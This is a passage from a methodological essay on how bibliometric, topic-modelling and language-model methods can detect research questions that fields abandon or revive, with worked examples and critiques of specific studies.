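3. Divide an earlier topic's 50 similarities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculate their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

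If p(j) is the resulting proportion for later topic j, the entropy is

H = −(sum over all j of p(j) · ln p(j))

Two examples with only three later topics show how the measure behaves:

| Similarities after step 3 | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) | 0.39 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | ln 3 | 1.10 |

With three later topics, an entropy of 0.39 means that the earlier topic has one clear successor, while the maximum of 1.10 means that it resembles all three equally. With 50 later topics, the maximum is ln 50, or about 3.91. Cheng and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the papers have spread out and the topic may have dissolved. The same calculation from a later topic to the earlier ones is meant to identify new topics.

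Many topics had an obvious match. A topic on memory and retrieval had 947 papers before 2012 and 725 after, with a similarity of 0.9997. The three earlier topics with the highest entropy had these leading words:

- "question", "answer", "address", "whether"
- "time", "event", "change", "temporal"
- "paradigm", "symbolic", "AI", "connectionist"

The last of these had 404 papers. Cheng and colleagues identify it with the debate between symbolic AI and connectionism, the neural-network approach. They conclude that the debate faded into obscurity once neural networks had proved successful in practice.

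### What high entropy can mean

The words in the other two lists could appear in almost any paper, so at most one of the three flagged topics looks like an abandoned question. A topic can have high entropy because researchers dropped its question, because it split into several active topics, or because it was never coherent. The invented examples below use three reference clusters, A, B and C, and three later topics.

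| What happened | Earlier topic's papers in A, B, C | Later topics' papers in A, B, C | Similarities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 100, 0, 0 | 5, 100, 0; 5, 0, 100; 5, 70, 70 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.10 |
| Split | 100, 0, 0 | 60, 80, 0; 60, 0, 80; 60, 57, 57 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Never coherent | 40, 30, 30 | 100, 0, 0; 0, 100, 0; 0, 0, 100 | 0.69, 0.51, 0.51 | 1.09 |

Entropy alone can't distinguish these cases, because dividing the similarities by their sum removes the difference between weak and strong ones. The raw similarities are more useful. If they are all close to zero, few later papers resemble the old ones. If they are high, the list of papers per reference cluster shows whether the earlier topic was already scattered. The time-and-event topic had significant similarities with many later topics, as expected for a topic made of generic words.

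If an earlier topic were completely abandoned, so that no later paper fell into any of its reference clusters, all its similarities would be zero and step 3 of the formula would divide zero by zero.

Other researchers interpret similar measures in almost the opposite way. *ASTRA* (2026), a map of institutions that combine art and technology, calculates the entropy of the clusters that an institution's nearest neighbours belong to. A high value identifies an institution that bridges several communities.

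A topic can also decline while its entropy stays low. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a topic, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their topic on knowledge and expertise had a near-perfect match after 2012 (similarity 0.9959), but it shrank from 651 papers to 468, and its share fell from 2.4% to 1.4%. They noticed the decline because the topic's rank by size dropped from 18th to 30th. Rank can also mislead, because a topic can rise in rank while its share falls. A topic on social interaction rose from 21st to 14th, which they suggest may reflect more interest in social networks, but its share fell from 2.3% to 1.8%.

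### Did the symbolic debate disappear?

There is reasonable evidence that the debate faded as a distinct topic. Apart from "AI", almost none of its leading words were leading words in any later topic. The symbolic side also seems to have faded within AI research itself. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) grouped subjects that occurred together in 257,000 papers and traced the groups through seven periods from 1990 to 2022. The group around expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, declined in all seven.

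However, the 404 papers may not all concern the debate. Their leading words also include "methodology", "within" and "traditional", and psychologists often use "paradigm" for an experimental procedure. Two of the topic's five most common journals are psychology journals. Cheng and colleagues take the journals as a sign that the topic had once been promising, but the two most common journals each published only five of the papers, about 1% of the total.

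The timing is also uncertain. The earlier period runs from 1950 to 2011, so a debate that ended in 1995 would look the same as one that ended in 2011. Cheng and colleagues say that people gradually abandoned symbolic AI from the 1990s. They also split the papers at 1986, when an influential book on connectionism appeared, and compared the earlier papers with those from 1987 to 1994. The later group included topics explicitly about connectionism. In a pilot analysis, the field's topics seemed to change more after 1986 than after 2012. Running the comparison for every possible year would show whether 2012 stands out.

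The debate may have ended because researchers settled it or lost interest, or it may have continued in other words. Cheng and colleagues call the practical verdict in favour of neural networks "perhaps premature", which suggests that they do not consider the question settled. The conference papers that Rothe and colleagues analysed show that work on neural networks continued while the word "connectionist" became rarer, but they do not show whether any of this work still addressed the old question.

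### Choices that change the result

Researchers usually choose the number of topics at least partly by judgement. Cheng and colleagues tried 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 topics, and picked 50 because those topics looked clear and neither too broad nor too specific. Rothe and colleagues used 20 to keep the results readable and limit computation, although the model's predictions kept improving slightly up to 100, the highest number they tried.

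The number of topics can determine whether a decline is visible. Chen, Tsutsui and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the topic evolution in a scientific domain*, applied LDA to 20,359 publications on information retrieval. A standard measure indicated 80 to 100 topics, but they wanted only the main ones and chose five. One of these, on querying databases, dominated in the early 1990s and fell to its lowest share by the 2010s. When they reduced the number to four, this topic merged with one on distributed query processing, whose share had been roughly stable, so the merged topic would hide part of the decline.

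Small questions are especially easy to miss. The earlier cognitive science topics contained 537 papers on average, and the 404-paper topic was the second smallest of the 50. A question with 40 papers would almost certainly have been part of a larger topic. If everyone had dropped it, a topic of average size would have lost about 7% of its papers, too few to suggest that a question had been abandoned. Hall and colleagues addressed this by choosing starting words for ten topics that their first run had missed, but this helps only if someone already knows which topics to look for.

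Results also change between runs, because many of these programs start from random choices. A common check is to repeat the analysis and keep the topics that recur, but Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Repeatability is not recovery*, show that this is not enough. They generated artificial documents from ten known topics and compared LDA's output with those topics. For each of five kinds of topic, they created 50 collections of 1,000 documents and ran LDA 50 times on each. The topics from different runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. The main exception was when the true topics had no words in common. LDA then recovered their leading words accurately.

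Coherence, a measure of how often a topic's leading words occur near each other, was not a reliable guide either. When the true topics overlapped, coherence was generally highest with fewer than ten topics. Merging related topics can produce a coherent list of words but remove the distinction needed to study abandonment. These experiments tested only LDA, but they are a reason not to treat NMF's reputation for stability as evidence that its topics are right.

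Words also change meaning. In the study of information retrieval, "language" moved from a topic about database query languages towards one about searching across human languages. A model that ignores dates can show this shift as the end of one topic and the growth of another, while a dynamic model can join two different questions into one continuous topic. Ben Schmidt argues in *keeping words in topic models* that graphs of single words have many of the same problems but make them easier to see.

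The reference clusters in Cheng and colleagues' method are only partly robust to changes in vocabulary. The researchers describe them as robust because topics are compared by the papers they contain, but NMF also builds the clusters from words. If earlier and later papers on one question share few words, they will probably fall into different clusters, and the question will seem to have vanished.

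The software may also leave out a topic that still exists. In the study by Belfiore and colleagues, the groups around reasoning and data mining both disappear from the later periods. Other evidence, including a 2007 editorial titled "Where are all the Intelligent Agents?", suggests that attention to reasoning really did decline. Data mining is missing only because of how the clustering algorithm selected groups.

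Comparing only two points in time can also misrepresent a topic's trend. *FutureLens* (2026), which tracks topics in papers and in their mentions of future work, found a topic whose share was 10.41 percentage points higher at the end of the period than at the start. Yet its typical yearly change, calculated from all pairs of years, was just below zero.

### Whether language models do better

Newer methods group documents by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. BERTopic, a widely used program, uses a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of embeddings and describes each group by the words that distinguish it from the others. This could help identify research questions that have been renamed, because papers on "cold fusion" and "low-energy nuclear reactions" might have similar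 embeddings even if they never use each other's terms.

BERTopic has drawbacks for tracking small questions. Its usual clustering algorithm treats documents outside the dense groups as outliers and doesn't assign them to a topic. If the number of papers on a question falls from 40 to five, the remaining papers may become outliers, and the question will seem to have ended when it has only become rare. Embeddings can also place papers on different questions close together because the papers use the same method.

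Recent evidence does not settle whether these methods track questions better. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) ran LDA, NMF and BERTopic on the same abstracts and reviewed each topic's leading words and typical abstracts. Such a review can show that a topic makes sense to a reader, but Magsarjav and colleagues showed in experiments that sensible topics can still be wrong. They also note that language models, like older topic models, can give different topics each time they are run.

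Researchers may also choose a topic model because its topics are clear. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes a study that used entropy to choose among BERTopic models, preferring those with distinct topics. The chosen topics are then clear partly because of the selection, so their clarity is weak evidence of how sharply the field itself is divided.

Chumachenko argues in *Quantifying hot topic dynamics in scientific literature* that dynamic and neural topic models often miss subtle changes in the meaning of known concepts. The claim is used to support a rival method, so it needs independent confirmation. A direct test would take a field whose history is known, such as cold fusion, and check whether a program groups papers written under the old and new names together without including unrelated work.

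Language models can also write titles for topics, which makes the output easier to read but can lead readers to overlook its faults. One topic in *FutureLens* consists largely of "et", "al" and publication years left over from citations in the text. *FutureLens* keeps such topics in its statistics but warns that a fluent title does not make them real scientific categories.

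## Citation networks and the movement of researchers

Topic models can fail to trace a question when its vocabulary changes, but citations don't depend on wording. Citations also show whether later papers build on one another or only cite the same famous paper.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific X-ray*, built a network around each of 71,431 publications with more than 1,000 citations. Each network contains the publication, the papers that cite it and the citations among those papers. The 1992 political book *The End of History and the Last Man* has over 6,000 citations, but its network did not become more complex. In the network of a 2001 paper on a statistical method in genetics, several of the citing papers became influential themselves.

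Li and colleagues infer that the book's topic has not moved forward. This inference may be too strong, because the network leaves out anyone who pursued the question without citing the book. But thousands of citations from papers that don't cite one another are weaker evidence of active research than a smaller group of papers that do.

### Co-citation clusters

Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, proposed measuring how closely two papers are related by their co-citation count, the number of later papers that cite both. Small used these counts to map part of particle physics. Papers that are often cited together form clusters, which researchers usually interpret as the shared foundations of a specialty.

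Bibliographic coupling, an older measure than co-citation, counts the references that two papers share. That count is fixed once both papers are published, while a co-citation count rises whenever a new paper cites both. Co-citation is therefore better suited to detecting revivals, because two forgotten papers from the 1950s can form a cluster in the 1990s if new papers start citing both.

Researchers follow a cluster over time by rebuilding the clusters for each period and matching each one to the most similar cluster in the next. One measure of similarity is the number of papers in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. A cluster of 10 papers that keeps 7 and gains 5 scores 7/15, or about 0.47. If a cluster keeps 70% of its papers each year, only about 17% of the original ones remain after five years. Each yearly match can look good while the cluster drifts to a different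 question, so comparing later clusters with the first one is also useful.

In *Mapping the Evolution of Scientific Fields*, Herrera, Roberts and Gulbahce (2009) applied this kind of matching to subject codes in physics papers instead of citations. They linked two codes if papers combined them more than 1.2 times as often as chance would predict, then followed groups of linked codes through 44 half-year periods from 1985 to 2006. Groups that had existed longer tended to contain more codes (a rank correlation of 0.59) and more papers (0.38). Older groups have also had more time to grow, so this doesn't show that size protects a field.

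The method would miss many abandonments and revivals. A group must contain at least nine codes that are all linked to one another, so a narrow question cannot form one. In the main analysis, each paper stays in the network for two and a half years, which hides short gaps. Because the matching compares only neighbouring periods, a group that disappears for five years and then returns counts as new. A search for revivals would have to compare each new group with every group that had ended earlier.

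### Old works that a field still cites

Reference publication year spectroscopy starts from a field's papers and looks for the old works that they cite unusually often. Marx, Bornmann and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy*, describe three steps:

1. Collect the field's papers and all their references.
2. Count the references by the year in which the cited work appeared.
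3. Find the works responsible for early years with unusually high counts.

To make peaks in reference counts visible, analysts compare each year's count with the median for the five years centred on it. If five consecutive years have 12, 15, 60, 14 and 18 references, the median is 15 and the middle year exceeds it by 45. Peaks are clearest for early years, when there were few publications and a single work can dominate the count.

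They tested the method on 23,443 papers that mention graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists isolated in 2004. Three of the four clearest early peaks came from work on graphite oxide, published in 1859–60, 1898 and 1958. The fourth came from a 1947 paper by Wallace, whose theory suggested that single carbon layers would have unusual electronic properties. Citations to Wallace rose immediately after 2004. Citations to the other works rose two years later, when chemists began looking for ways to make graphene.

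This could be a revival of old research, but the references can't establish that. The papers that announced the discovery cite nothing from before 1981, and the discoverers did not discuss its history until three years later. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish rediscovering old work from looking for precursors after a discovery. Chemists may have begun citing the 1958 paper again simply because they needed its recipe, regardless of the question it originally addressed.

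The second test used about 1.4 million references from 62,412 papers on solar cells. One peak, in 1839, came from Becquerel's reports of the first photovoltaic system. The clearest peak was in 1961, when Shockley and Queisser published a paper on the efficiency of solar cells that went almost unnoticed for decades. The method therefore found a sleeping beauty without first examining each paper's citation history.

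Reference publication year spectroscopy is better at tracing the background of a revival than at finding abandoned questions, because a question that nobody studies has no recent papers with references to count. It also misses works when researchers credit a later author who cites them. The results depend heavily on the choice of papers, and *Revolutions in science* (2022) warns that including too many peripheral ones leads to mistakes about a field's roots.

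### Main path analysis

Main path analysis looks for the chain of citations along which a field mainly developed. Hummon and Doreian introduced it in 1989. According to *Order in Innovation* (2023), the first such analysis traced the advances that led to the discovery of the structure of DNA.

Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, explain a popular version. It considers every route through the citations from the oldest paper to the newest and counts how many of them use each link. For a link from an older paper u to a newer paper v,

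path count = (routes from the oldest paper to u) × (routes from v to the newest paper)

The main path is the route whose links have the highest total.

Suppose papers B and C cite the oldest paper, A. D cites B and C, and E cites D. F also cites A, and G cites F. The newest paper, H, cites E, F and G.

| Route | Path counts of its links | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–D–E–H | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
| A–C–D–E–H | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
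| A–F–G–H | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| A–F–H | 2, 1 | 3 |

Two routes tie for first place, so a program that reports only one will leave out either B or C, even though they are equally important. Price and Evans found that a single path also omitted many papers of similar importance in over twenty networks built from real data. They recommend ignoring the path counts and keeping every paper on any of the longest chains. In the example, this keeps both B and C.

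Some programs build the path one step at a time, always taking the link with the highest count. Starting from A, such a program would go to F, because that link has a count of 2 and the others have 1. It would never reach D or E, although both of the best routes pass through them.

The dates along the path may be the most useful part for a study of revival. A link that spans decades means that a later paper cited the old work directly and that others then built on the later paper. However, gaps in a database can produce a similar pattern. *Historical Bibliometrics* (2011) lists missing volumes of the *Philosophical Magazine*, a physics journal, including all those from 1945 to 1948. If a paper's reference list is missing, the chain breaks there, and a route around it may seem to skip a period when people were working on the question.

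The method also assumes that the field is fairly self-contained. *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* (2009) expects a main path only where a field does not draw heavily on knowledge from other fields. Even then, being on the path does not show that a paper was right. *Cited References and Medical Subject Headings (MeSH) as Two Different Knowledge Representations* (2016) found a path of 40 papers among 3,416, and one of the 40 had been retracted. Other papers on the path cited it 16 times, 13 of them after the retraction.

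A 2025 preprint, *The Many Faces of Awakening*, used main path analysis to check whether princes, the papers credited with awakening sleeping beauties, passed on the neglected ideas. It examined six well-known pairs from the hard sciences and found that the prince's position often did not match its supposed role. Some princes were only partly responsible for connecting the old paper to later work, and at least one had no connection to the old paper's line of descent.

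The preprint concludes that the usual methods, which look for bursts of citations or for papers often cited together with the sleeping beauty, identify the papers that attracted attention, which may not be the ones that transmitted the idea. Van Raan's 2004 article, for example, does not cite the Garfield essay that it supposedly awakened.

The complete disconnections are the strongest part of this evidence, because a prince off the main path may still have been important. The preprint used a step-by-step search like the one that missed D and E, so it could have left an important prince off the path. The preprint also sorts awakenings into six types based on six pairs, so the types are best treated as hypotheses to test on other cases.

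### Two camps in AI research

In *Neurons spike back*, a history of neural networks, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) mapped co-citations between authors instead of papers. From 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", they took the 100 most cited authors and linked those often cited together. A community detection algorithm divided the network into two cohesive groups. This division fits their account of AI's history as a struggle between the symbolic approach and neural networks.

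The map is good evidence of two separate research communities, but it does not show that they were asking different questions. Both wanted to build intelligent machines but disagreed about how. The map combines publications from all years, so it does not show when either group rose or fell. It omits neural-network papers that do not mention artificial intelligence, and it represents each author as a single point, which hides any change of interests during a career.

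### Testing Kuhn's account of scientific change

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until a revolution replaces it. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* explains that a paradigm also defines which problems are legitimate to study. A revolution could therefore make researchers drop many questions at about the same time, and a citation network might show the break.

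Marx and Bornmann (2010), in *How accurately does Thomas Kuhn’s model of paradigm change describe the transition*, looked for such a break in cosmology's change from a static universe to the Big Bang theory. Using historical reconstruction and citation analysis, they linked the change to many people, publications and dates, and concluded that the paradigm had shifted slowly and piecemeal rather than in one short revolution.

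The historian Helge Kragh objects that the cosmology study misdescribes the event. In *Cosmology and Science Education* (Kragh, 2012), he explains that astronomers gave up the static universe in the early 1930s, for reasons unrelated to a Big Bang. In the mid-1960s they abandoned a different rival to the Big Bang, the steady-state theory, in which the universe expands but always looks much the same. Treating two changes some thirty years apart as one makes the result look gradual even if each change was quick. The study is therefore weak evidence against Kuhn, and a better test would analyse the two changes separately.

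Kragh adds two warnings about the numbers. Cosmology's share of physics papers fell from 0.4% in 1950 to slightly under 0.3% in 1970, so the dramatic growth in the number of cosmology papers in the 1960s is weaker evidence of a revolution than it appears. Edwin Hubble's 1929 paper on the distances and motions of galaxies received only three citations in scientific journals in 1929 and 1930, although textbooks often say it caused a sensation.

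Researchers can also abandon an answer without abandoning the question. Cosmologists continued to study the history of the universe after rejecting the steady-state theory, but a co-citation cluster built around the theory's main papers would have declined.

Plate tectonics is closer to a revived question. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that continents move, but new evidence from the ocean floor revived it in the 1960s. In *The emergence of plate tectonics and the Kuhnian model of paradigm shift*, Marx and Bornmann (2013) studied this change through 52 key papers, using HistCite, a program that draws the citations among a set of publications. They add to Kuhn's account that a new paradigm succeeds only if several prerequisites are all met, such as confirmation by independent data and methods.

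This condition could explain why a question returns decades after researchers dropped it, since one missing prerequisite would have been enough to hold it back. But the 52 papers came from reviews of the subject written after the outcome was known, so citations among them can hardly test the accepted history, though they can illustrate it. A test would also need ideas that met some of the prerequisites and still failed.

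Citations to a revolutionary paper may look ordinary. In 1971 the geoscientist Henry Menard predicted that citations to Harry Hess's 1962 paper on the history of ocean basins, a founding work of plate tectonics, would peak in 1968. *How is a revolutionary scientific paper cited?* (2020) finds that he was close. A peak around six years after publication is normal for any paper, so the timing alone would not have identified Hess's paper as revolutionary.

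*The Social and Cognitive Dynamics of Paradigmatic Change* (2008) gives a more optimistic account, reporting that Kuhn's phases correspond to characteristic changes in citation measures and that these measures reduce historians' reliance on qualitative judgement. The dispute over cosmology suggests that this benefit is limited, because someone still has to decide which event the citations are evidence of.

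### Who enters a field after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths win mainly because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, working paper 2015, journal version 2019) tested a version of this idea by studying the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Scientists may leave a field voluntarily because it is already declining, but a premature death usually has nothing to do with the state of the field, so it shows more clearly what one person's departure causes.

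After the death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer papers in the affected subfields. Other scientists published 8.6% more papers there on average. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and their authors were more likely to be new to the subfield.

A yearly count of papers could miss this change almost completely. Suppose collaborators publish 20 papers a year in a subfield and others publish 100. If the collaborators' output halved and the others' rose by 8.6%, the total would fall from 120 to about 119.

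The newcomers often worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, but Azoulay and colleagues found that they drew on a different body of earlier research. Citation methods can therefore make a flourishing question look abandoned, because the old co-citation cluster can shrink and the old authors can disappear as newcomers cite different papers. Before concluding that researchers have abandoned a question, one should look for newcomers by subject as well as by citations.

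Azoulay and colleagues suggest that leading scientists hold on to their position too long, and that outsiders are reluctant to challenge them. But outsiders faced intellectual, social and financial barriers, and entered only the subfields that were less hostile to ideas from elsewhere. The results come from elite life scientists, whose subfields have many potential newcomers. A small theoretical field may have nobody to take over.

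### Following the authors who leave

The work researchers publish after leaving a topic can help show whether they dropped its question or renamed it. One would list everyone who published regularly on the topic while it was active, collect their later work from as many sources as possible, and check whether it cites the old papers.

| Later work by the former authors | Citations to the old papers | Most likely explanation |
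|---|---|---|
| Same problem, new name | Frequent, often several together | They renamed the question |
| Same problem and name, different venue | Frequent | They moved the work |
| Problems that rely on the old result | As settled knowledge, or none | They answered or absorbed the question |
| Unrelated problems | Rare | They dropped the question |
| None found | None | Unknown |

Following the researchers who remained in cold fusion would lead to their work under the field's newer names. Someone would still have to read a sample of the later work, because researchers often cite their own old papers after moving on to a different problem.

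The last row of the table needs particular care because authors with no later publications may have retired, taken jobs outside research or continued in places that the databases do not cover. Common names cause further errors, since a program may merge two people's records or split one person's. It also helps to measure what share of each person's papers concern the topic. Someone whose share falls from eight papers in ten to one in ten has mostly left the topic, but a simple list of active authors would still include them.

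People leave active topics too, so the number of departures means little without a comparison. Suppose that 40 people work on a topic, and each year 20% leave and 8 newcomers replace them. If newcomers stop arriving, only about 13 people will remain after five years, even though the departure rate has not changed. The topic would have declined because it stopped attracting people, and asking former authors why they left would not explain the decline.

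Departures from small groups are especially hard to interpret. If five people work on a question and each has an independent 20% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 26% chance that at least two will leave that year. In a field that depends on a few authors, as agent foundations does, losing 40% of them in one year could easily be a coincidence.

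## Reading papers for the questions they ask

Someone using citation counts, topic models or author records still has to work out which question a group of papers addressed. Researchers in text mining have tried to record the questions directly by finding sentences in which authors describe what is unknown or what should happen next. With a complete record of these questions, one could take a question from 1995 and check whether anyone was still raising it in 2015.

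### Sentences that state a gap

Researchers usually start by writing rules for what counts as a gap and using them to label a sample of sentences by hand. They compare their labels to see whether different readers apply the rules the same way. They then train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled sentences how to label new ones, and test it on sentences not used in training.

In *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge*, Boguslav, Salem and colleagues (2021) searched research on nutrition in pregnancy for "statements of ignorance", sentences in which authors indicate that knowledge is missing or incomplete. Each contains a cue such as "unknown" or "contradictory". A program marked the known cues in 60 full articles, and two annotators deleted the wrong marks, added missing ones and sorted the cues into 13 categories, such as "full unknown" and "future work".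 Almost every cue can also appear where there is no gap. The "unknown parameters" of a statistical model, for example, are just quantities the method will estimate.

They measured agreement by treating one annotator's labels as correct and calculating the other's F1 from precision (the share of marked items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that are marked). The F1 was 87% for sentences and 78% for categories. Both annotators started from the same marked-up text, which probably raised these figures. A simple neural network then reached an F1 of 85% at finding the sentences, but the corpus was too small to test it on a separate set of articles.

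These statements are too broad a category for tracking questions. They make up 3,852 of the 7,304 sentences in the corpus, or 53%, and more than half of the cues fall into two categories that include words such as "support" and "associated". A sentence reporting that two things are associated may not raise a question anyone intends to pursue. *RecSOI*, a system that recommends research directions, uses only five of the 13 categories, and those five account for 13% of the cues in the 60 articles. Searching for literal questions would be far too narrow, because the "explicit question" category contains only 84 of the 10,289 cues.

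Abstracts also leave out most of these statements. In a separate review of 736 abstracts, Boguslav and colleagues found about seven per abstract, compared with 64 in an average full article.

In *Revealing and Exploring the Literature's Known Unknowns*, Boguslav (2023) combined the classifier with a program that recognises biomedical concepts, so that people can search the statements by topic or by a list of genes. A search for vitamin D identified the immune system, the respiratory system and brain development as areas with many open questions. Tagging concepts makes it easier to find differently worded statements about the same gene or vitamin, though two statements about vitamin D can still concern different questions.

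In *A Search Engine for Discovery of Scientific Challenges and Directions*, Lahav, Saad Falcon and colleagues (2021) used two labels for sentences in papers on COVID-19. A "challenge" mentions a problem, limitation, failure or gap in knowledge. A "direction" suggests further research, or offers a hypothesis or a hint that something is worth exploring. A sentence can be both. Four experts labelled 2,894 sentences, and agreement between pairs of experts averaged an F1 of 85% for challenges and 88% for directions. Online crowd workers found the task too difficult and tended to overlook relevant sentences.

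The best classifier had an F1 of 78% for challenges and 77% for directions. For challenges, its precision was 74% and its recall 83%. A list of keywords had a precision of only 54%, because words such as "problem" and "destroyed" are misleading out of context. In a paper on a virus, for instance, a sentence about destroying the virus's structure may describe a success.

The classifier's precision would probably be lower on ordinary text. Lahav and colleagues chose many sentences because they contained promising keywords, and about 40% of their sample stated a challenge. If only 10% of sentences in ordinary text stated a challenge, and the classifier made mistakes at the same rates, only about a third of the sentences it flagged would actually state one.

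The search engine covers 550,000 papers and includes only the sentences about which the classifier was most confident. In tests with 19 researchers and clinicians, it helped them find challenges and directions better than PubMed did. A search engine can be useful even if it misses many sentences, but a study of abandonment needs much higher recall, because a claim that nobody raised a question after 2005 could be wrong if a single sentence was missed.

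### Questions that authors leave implicit

Many papers address a question without stating it in any one sentence. Large language models can try to reconstruct the question from the text as a whole. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes a procedure that produced 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. A model first extracts a paper's main ideas and the earlier work that most influenced it. It then infers what was missing from that earlier work and turns each gap into a question.

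The model may also use its wider scientific knowledge when it writes the questions. A model trained on recent papers might describe a gap from 1995 in terms that people adopted only later, which would make the old question look more like its modern successors than it was. One could guard against this by requiring the model to quote the passage behind each question and asking specialists to check a sample.

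### Whether anyone did the proposed work

Many papers end with suggestions for future work, which makes it possible to check whether anyone followed them. Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, did this for natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language. They used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions from 23,113 papers published between 1979 and 2025, then processed each suggestion as follows:

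1. Collect later papers that cite the original paper.
2. Search for other later papers with similar abstracts. The similarity score gives 70% weight to embeddings and 30% to shared words. Keep at most five papers that score 0.45 or more.
3. Ask a language model whether each later paper's abstract shows that its authors did all, part or none of the suggested work.

A suggestion counted as addressed if the model found that at least one later paper had done all or part of the work. By this standard, later papers addressed 50% of the suggestions, and the median delay was two years.

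Two people who were not among the authors checked 200 suggestions, 50 from each of four groups. They often disagreed with each other as well as with the model:

| Model's verdict | Suggestions checked | Addressed, according to the stricter annotator | Addressed, according to the other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed, high confidence | 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Addressed, lower confidence | 50 | 34 | 34 |
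| Not addressed, despite a similar later paper | 50 | 0 | 23 |
| Not addressed | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 100 suggestions the model counted as addressed, the stricter annotator accepted 73 and the other annotator accepted 79. A study of abandonment depends more on the 100 the model counted as not addressed. The stricter annotator found one mistake among them, and the other found 24. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole corpus, because the four groups aren't equally common in it.

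The annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each answered "addressed", they agreed on about 69% of the suggestions, compared with 49% expected by chance. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding what counts as doing the suggested work, and a better language model would not remove it.

Boriceanu and colleagues multiply the 50% by the stricter annotator's 73% to get a conservative estimate of about 37%. This corrects for suggestions the model wrongly counted as addressed, but not for addressed ones it missed. The search found no later paper to check for 16.3% of all suggestions, which count as not addressed by default. These make up about a third of the suggestions that seem to have been ignored, so it would be a mistake to call all of those abandoned.

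About 18% of the addressed suggestions had their first follow-up more than ten years later, but someone would need to read these cases before counting any as revivals. Only 3% had their first follow-up between six and ten years later, and interest in a suggestion would be unlikely to dip and recover in this way so often. Boriceanu and colleagues suspect that wrong publication dates explain a small number of the extreme delays, and loose matches could explain others.

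About 93% of the addressed suggestions were taken up in papers that shared no author with the original paper. The true figure may be lower because the comparison relied on names. Even so, following a question's original authors would probably miss most of the people who continue it, although it can help show whether those authors renamed the question.

### When two questions are the same

Once a program has extracted questions from many papers, the next step is to identify which of them are the same question in different words. Comparing all 1,434 questions in the computer science dataset with one another would mean checking more than a million pairs. A program therefore usually selects likely pairs first, often by comparing embeddings. A person or a language model then checks only those pairs, so any match the program misses is lost.

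A false split occurs when a program counts one question as two. Suppose biologists in the 1990s ask, "How do eels find their spawning grounds?" From 2010, their successors ask, "What cues guide orientation in migrating *Anguilla*?", using the scientific name for the eels. A program that fails to match the two will report that biologists abandoned one question and later started on another.

A false merge treats two questions as one. Suppose one group studies whether coffee slows memory loss in old age, and another studies whether it helps students remember lectures. The first group stops in 2005 and the second continues. If a program records both questions as "Does coffee improve memory?", it will show continuous activity even though the first group dropped its question. If the second group had started only in 2015, the program would instead show a revival that never happened.

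Even a low error rate can cause many false merges when a program makes many comparisons. Suppose a program compares an abandoned question with 20 later papers on related subjects and wrongly accepts 3% of such pairs. If the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance of at least one false match, which would be enough to make the question look active. Requiring two matches would cut the chance of this mistake to about 12%, but any question with only one real follow-up would then look abandoned.

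False splits are most damaging for questions with few follow-up papers. If a program misses 30% of true matches, a question with one follow-up paper will seem to have none 30% of the time, but this will almost never happen to a question with five.

A chain of matched questions can also drift to a different question, as co-citation clusters can, so one should compare the last question directly with the first.

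The annotators' disagreement over near-matches shows that some pairs have no clearly right answer. One can at least apply both a strict and a loose standard. If a question has no later matches even under the loose standard, the evidence that it was abandoned is much stronger, provided that the search covered the places where follow-ups would appear.

### Named problems in mathematics

Matching is easier in mathematics because many open problems have names and exact statements. Mathematicians writing decades apart can refer to the Collatz conjecture and mean the same thing. SciLag's *What is Problem Mining?* describes a tool that scans the full text of arXiv papers for discussions of open problems and conjectures, so collecting them is partly automated too.

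djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results found with AI. This was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026). AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of these, and people working alone resolved seven.

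A count like this is possible because each problem has a status as well as a name. If papers mention a problem less often after someone solves it, the solution probably caused the decline. If mentions decline while the problem is still open, mathematicians may have dropped it.

Mentions are a weaker guide to whether anyone is working on a problem. Number theorists, for example, have long published results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, without trying to prove it. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, and papers will presumably go on mentioning it as a theorem. A problem could also keep its place in the ranking for years after the last serious attempt to solve it.

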